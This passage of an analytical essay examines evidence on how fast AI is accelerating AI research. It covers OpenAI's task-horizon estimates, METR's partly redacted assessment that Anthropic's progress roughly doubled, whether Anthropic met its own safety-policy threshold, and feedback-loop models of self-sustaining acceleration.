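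OpenAI's success rates for longer tasks lead to a similar result. If we assume that success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer, and take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges, the October rates of 46 and 35 per cent imply a 50 per cent horizon of 2.2 hours but an 80 per cent horizon of only 16 minutes. The 80 per cent horizon is so much shorter because success declines slowly with length, so agents reach that rate only on very short tasks. It is also a rougher estimate, because it extends the curve well below two hours.

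Naam's addendum responds to several objections, including that ECI may be a poor basis for predicting horizons. But a 33-fold gap is five doublings. At roughly five ECI points per doubling, the prediction would have to be off by about 25 points to explain the gap, more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Another objection is that Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which may be far ahead of the other two companies. Such a lead could explain part of the 133-fold gap, which compares OpenAI's work with the best model from any company. It can't explain the 33-fold gap, because for that figure Naam matches the prediction to OpenAI's own models.

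The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Someone has checked the tasks in a benchmark, but a researcher may ask for a fix to a bug that doesn't exist, or for an experiment that needs data the agent can't open. If a fifth of the requests are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds on only 80 per cent of them. The table applies the same curve to OpenAI's figures for March and October, with and without this assumption.

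| Assumption | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task is possible | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| One task in five is impossible (horizons for the rest) | 1.2 hours | 4.1 hours | 19 minutes | 44 minutes |

Impossible tasks could therefore explain a threefold gap, but not a 33-fold one. They affect the trend more. Naam argues that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. The first row of the table is consistent with this, showing hardly any growth in seven months, but in the second row the 80 per cent horizon more than doubles. The 50 per cent horizon doubles every five months in the first row and every 3.9 months in the second, which is close to METR's 3.6.

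The two kinds of horizon also measure time differently. METR's contractors were new to the code they worked on, while OpenAI estimates how long a person would need for a task in its own research. If an insider can do in one hour what takes a contractor four, the same AI ability gives a horizon four times as long on the benchmark. According to Fithian's analysis, a horizon of 12 minutes is also in the range where tasks of very different lengths are almost equally hard for AI, so a large ratio between two horizons can correspond to a smaller difference in difficulty than the ratio suggests.

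Naam is probably right that a benchmark horizon of many hours doesn't mean companies can reliably hand over research tasks of that length. The evidence for much slower progress inside companies is weaker, because it depends on how many tasks were impossible and how delegation changed. OpenAI could estimate the number of impossible tasks by asking its researchers to attempt a random sample of those its agents failed.

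## The measured speed-up at Anthropic and its rival explanations

OpenAI's figures show how much work its agents do, but not whether its models are improving faster as a result. METR studied that question at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up.

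### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

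Anthropic shared with METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on staff numbers and AI use, and data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also learned when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's staff. These dates let METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of what they could do.

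Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it did so to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts for future models and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was allowed to disclose where its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but readers have to trust its judgement about what that evidence means. Publishing everything might not settle the argument, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

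### How much faster

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Estimates of how much faster AECI has grown since October 2025 vary with the analysis.

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
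| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95 per cent interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. One of those assumptions is how difficulty is spread across the tasks in a benchmark. A model that solves the last few unsolved tasks has improved a lot if they are far harder than the rest, but only a little if they are slightly harder. Brinsa reports that changing this assumption gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The choice matters more now because recent models solve most of the tasks in many of Anthropic's benchmarks.

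METR offers two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. The analysis may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger.

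The unreleased models make a lasting change of pace more likely. The public models alone could be explained by a single large jump at Claude Mythos, with progress then continuing at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the newer internal models rule this out, and notes that they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A jump could still be part of the explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope, and found that this matched the points quite well.

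### How much of it AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the extra speed. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also estimate a speed-up of 1.7. They are forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, and the result surprised them. Less than three months earlier, their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent.

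The 80 per cent is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, though METR could say that it did not involve AI. Although researchers saw "signs of life", METR found that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. If AI caused most of the acceleration, it therefore did so mainly by helping people.

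### When Anthropic met its own threshold

These estimates matter because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly attributable to AI. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

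METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

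In the first week of November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it might soon meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because it applies to a doubling that the company either observes or expects.

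Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The disagreement is partly about attribution. METR's central estimate meets the threshold if the overall pace has to double and AI only has to be a plausible cause, but a speed-up of 1.7 falls short if AI alone has to double the pace. The policy also compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR's baseline includes Anthropic's slow period.

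### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more than two.

The first step is to separate the contribution of algorithms from that of training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must supply all the extra progress. Their pace must triple if they used to supply half of progress, or rise 2.5-fold if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

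Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally and combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Under that assumption, if compute stays the same, research effort is proportional to the square root of labour, so doubling research effort takes 4 times as much labour and tripling it takes 9 times as much.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. The number of human researchers keeps growing at its old rate, so AI has to help more and more to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of faster progress, AI must be making researchers about ten times as productive. That would be like giving each researcher ten working days per calendar day, rather than a team of ten people, who would duplicate work and have to coordinate.

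Cotra's last step affects the result more than the others, as a calculation with the Jones model shows. The table assumes that λ is 1, that efficiency would otherwise have tripled in a year, and that the faster pace has lasted six months.

| Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Labour needed at the start | After six months, if r is 2 | After six months, if r is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 7 times | 12 times |
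| 2.5 times | 6 times | 14 times | 32 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | 27 times | 81 times |

In the first row with an r of 1, efficiency after six months at double speed is about 1.7 times what it would have been, so each further percentage gain takes 1.7 times as much effort. Staying at double speed therefore requires 2 × 1.7, or about 3.5, times the usual research effort. Labour has to increase by the square of that, to 12 times its usual level.

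In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the estimate of ten, but the same reasoning could have matched any answer from 7 to 81, so the agreement adds little support. METR itself considered the polls, in which staff voted with emoji, very loose evidence. Nobody believes that AI makes Anthropic's researchers 81 times as productive, so if r is near 1, either algorithmic progress has sped up by much less than three times or something besides AI labour has contributed a lot.

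### The same jump, a year later

After METR published its assessment, a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, offered a different explanation in a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. Agents were too weak then to have caused the speed-up. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024, but their pace also roughly doubled in late 2025. That doubling may simply be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning arriving later at Anthropic.

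Scores published by Epoch AI support much of this. The best reasoning models have gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for the best models without reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 13.4 points more than o1-mini, released eleven months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came ten months after GPT-5 and scored 12.5 points more. Both gains come to about 15 points a year, so the best public models did not improve faster in the second period, even though AI was doing far more of the research by then.

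The scores also show a speed-up at Anthropic, though its size depends on which model is counted last. Anthropic's models gained about 13 ECI points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then to Fable 5 in June 2026, they gained 22 points a year, which is 1.7 times as fast. Claude Opus 5 came out six weeks after Fable 5 and scored slightly lower. If the second period ends with Opus 5 instead, the ratio is 1.4.

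The timing is a problem for nostalgebraist's account. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and it scored 7.5 points higher than the model released four months earlier. Progress then slowed, and the lasting speed-up came about nine months later. The account therefore holds only if Anthropic greatly expanded reinforcement learning in late 2025, well after it first adopted the method. METR's finding that training compute did not grow unusually fast limits how this could have happened. Anthropic might have moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, or found ways to get much more from the same compute.

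The unreleased models that Mowshowitz mentions don't show which explanation is right. They are evidence against a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but nostalgebraist proposes a lasting change of pace, and they are equally consistent with that. A new training method could keep producing gains for a long time, as training models to reason has done across the industry since 2024.

METR thinks that factors other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025, so METR and nostalgebraist may both be right about that period. They disagree about what has kept progress fast since then. METR estimates that without AI, Anthropic's pace would have fallen back to about 1.2 times the old rate by October 2026. If reinforcement learning explains the whole change, the pace without AI would still be about 1.9 times the old rate.

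The redacted evidence could help decide between these explanations. METR saw how much compute went into pretraining and into reinforcement learning, and a sudden shift towards reinforcement learning in late 2025 would support nostalgebraist's explanation. METR also saw estimates of algorithmic progress. If pretraining efficiency had improved faster during 2026, reinforcement learning could not explain that part of the acceleration, and help from AI would be a better candidate. But hiring could also have sped up pretraining research, so even the full data might leave AI's share of the speed-up uncertain. A randomised trial of the kind Cunningham and colleagues propose would measure that share more directly.

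### Which part of the loop looks stronger

Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that the evidence strongly suggests full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, because AI already seems to be helping much more. He thinks the evidence makes continued acceleration after automation only moderately more likely. To explain why, he divides the feedback loop into three stages, which rearrange the three responses that Cunningham and colleagues multiply together.

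| Stage | Davidson's change of view | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Higher ECI leads to more research labour | Much stronger than he thought | Labour seems to have grown a great deal during about two years' worth of ordinary ECI gains |
| More labour leads to more research effort | Slightly stronger | Progress sped up without faster growth in training compute |
| More research effort leads to higher ECI | A bit stronger | Some of the speed-up came from progress becoming easier |

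The middle stage depends on how well labour can replace compute. If labour alone had made algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast, that would rule out an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 with equal weights, because the gain could then be at most a factor of two. A speed-up of that size could not test the higher ceilings at elasticities closer to 1, which Davidson finds more plausible.

Davidson also became more cautious between versions. In the first, of 12 November, he wrote that the speed-up "rules out" strong views about bottlenecks. In the revision of 18 November, he wrote that it counts against the most extreme view, and added that hiring or experimental compute might also have grown faster. METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, which is one use of chips. If Anthropic ran many more experiments because it had more chips for them, the speed-up would be little evidence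 of what labour can do with a fixed supply of chips.

METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives this as one reason the assessment matters despite its limits. But METR was not confident in this finding, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Anthropic also expects to keep adding chips during that year, so an absence of bottlenecks would not show what would happen if the chip supply stopped growing.

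Davidson argues that sceptics cannot dismiss the evidence by denying that AI caused the speed-up. If research effort did not rise much, each unit of effort must have produced more progress, which strengthens the last stage of the loop. This is right for that period, but the gain may not last. Reinforcement learning could have opened up a batch of easy improvements, as happened with chess engines, in which case r would look high only until researchers had used them up.

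A loop can also double the pace of progress without being strong enough to sustain acceleration. Suppose its strength is 0.6, close to what Cunningham and colleagues calculated from their rough figures. Each improvement that comes from new staff and chips leads to 0.6 of a further improvement, which leads to 0.36 of another, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. If staff and chips kept growing at their usual rates, algorithmic progress would rise to 2.5 times the pace they could support alone and then hold steady. By the reasoning in Cotra's first step, that is enough to double overall progress if algorithms previously supplied two-thirds of it.

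If the loop's strength is above 1, AECI growth should keep getting steeper. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently doubled it. That would mean progress was speeding up, but a loop with a strength of 0.6 would also speed it up gradually until the pace reached its new level. It would take at least another year of scores to tell whether the pace was levelling off.

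### From fourfold to twelvefold uplift

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its technical staff were four times as productive with AI. In the October polls, the figure was 12. If both are right, uplift tripled in about six months. We can compare that with the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, a rise in research effort of about 15 per cent per ECI point.

A tripling of uplift passes only if the models in the two surveys are less than about 7 points apart. Compounding the rounded figure of 15 per cent raises that limit to just under 8. But labour is only part of research effort, and the result changes greatly with labour's share.

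| Points between the two surveys | Rise per point if labour is all of research effort | If labour is half | If labour is a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 12% | 8% |
| 7 | 17% | 8% | 5% |
| 10 | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| 14.5 | 8% | 4% | 3% |

The last row is the most realistic. On METR's graph, as dprkay reads it, AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year, or 14.5 in six months. At that pace, uplift would have had to triple in less than three months to pass. AECI points may be slightly smaller than ECI points. Before the speed-up, AECI rose by about 15 points a year, while Anthropic's public models gained about 13 ECI points a year. Converting at that ratio gives a gap of about 12 ECI points and a rise of 9 per cent per point, which is still below the threshold even if labour makes up all of research effort.

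That is also the average Cunningham and colleagues found for the earlier rise from no uplift to fourfold, so these two surveys don't show the return on each point increasing. Lifland and colleagues conclude that the return must have increased recently, because AI's contribution to the pace of research has grown so quickly. In one version of their calculation, they assume no meaningful automation a year earlier, which makes the recent rise steeper.

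Staff may have overestimated their gains in the April survey, which could hide such an increase. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything. If the true figure in April was 2 and the October figure of 12 is accurate, uplift rose sixfold. Over 14.5 points, that is 13 per cent per point, close to the threshold. If staff overestimated by the same factor both times, the rise is still threefold and the result stays the same.

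The calculation is only an illustration, because the two surveys used different methods, neither measured research effort, and the threshold depends on r. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, the threshold could fall to about 7 per cent. The reported uplift would then meet the threshold if labour made up all of research effort, but not if it made up half.
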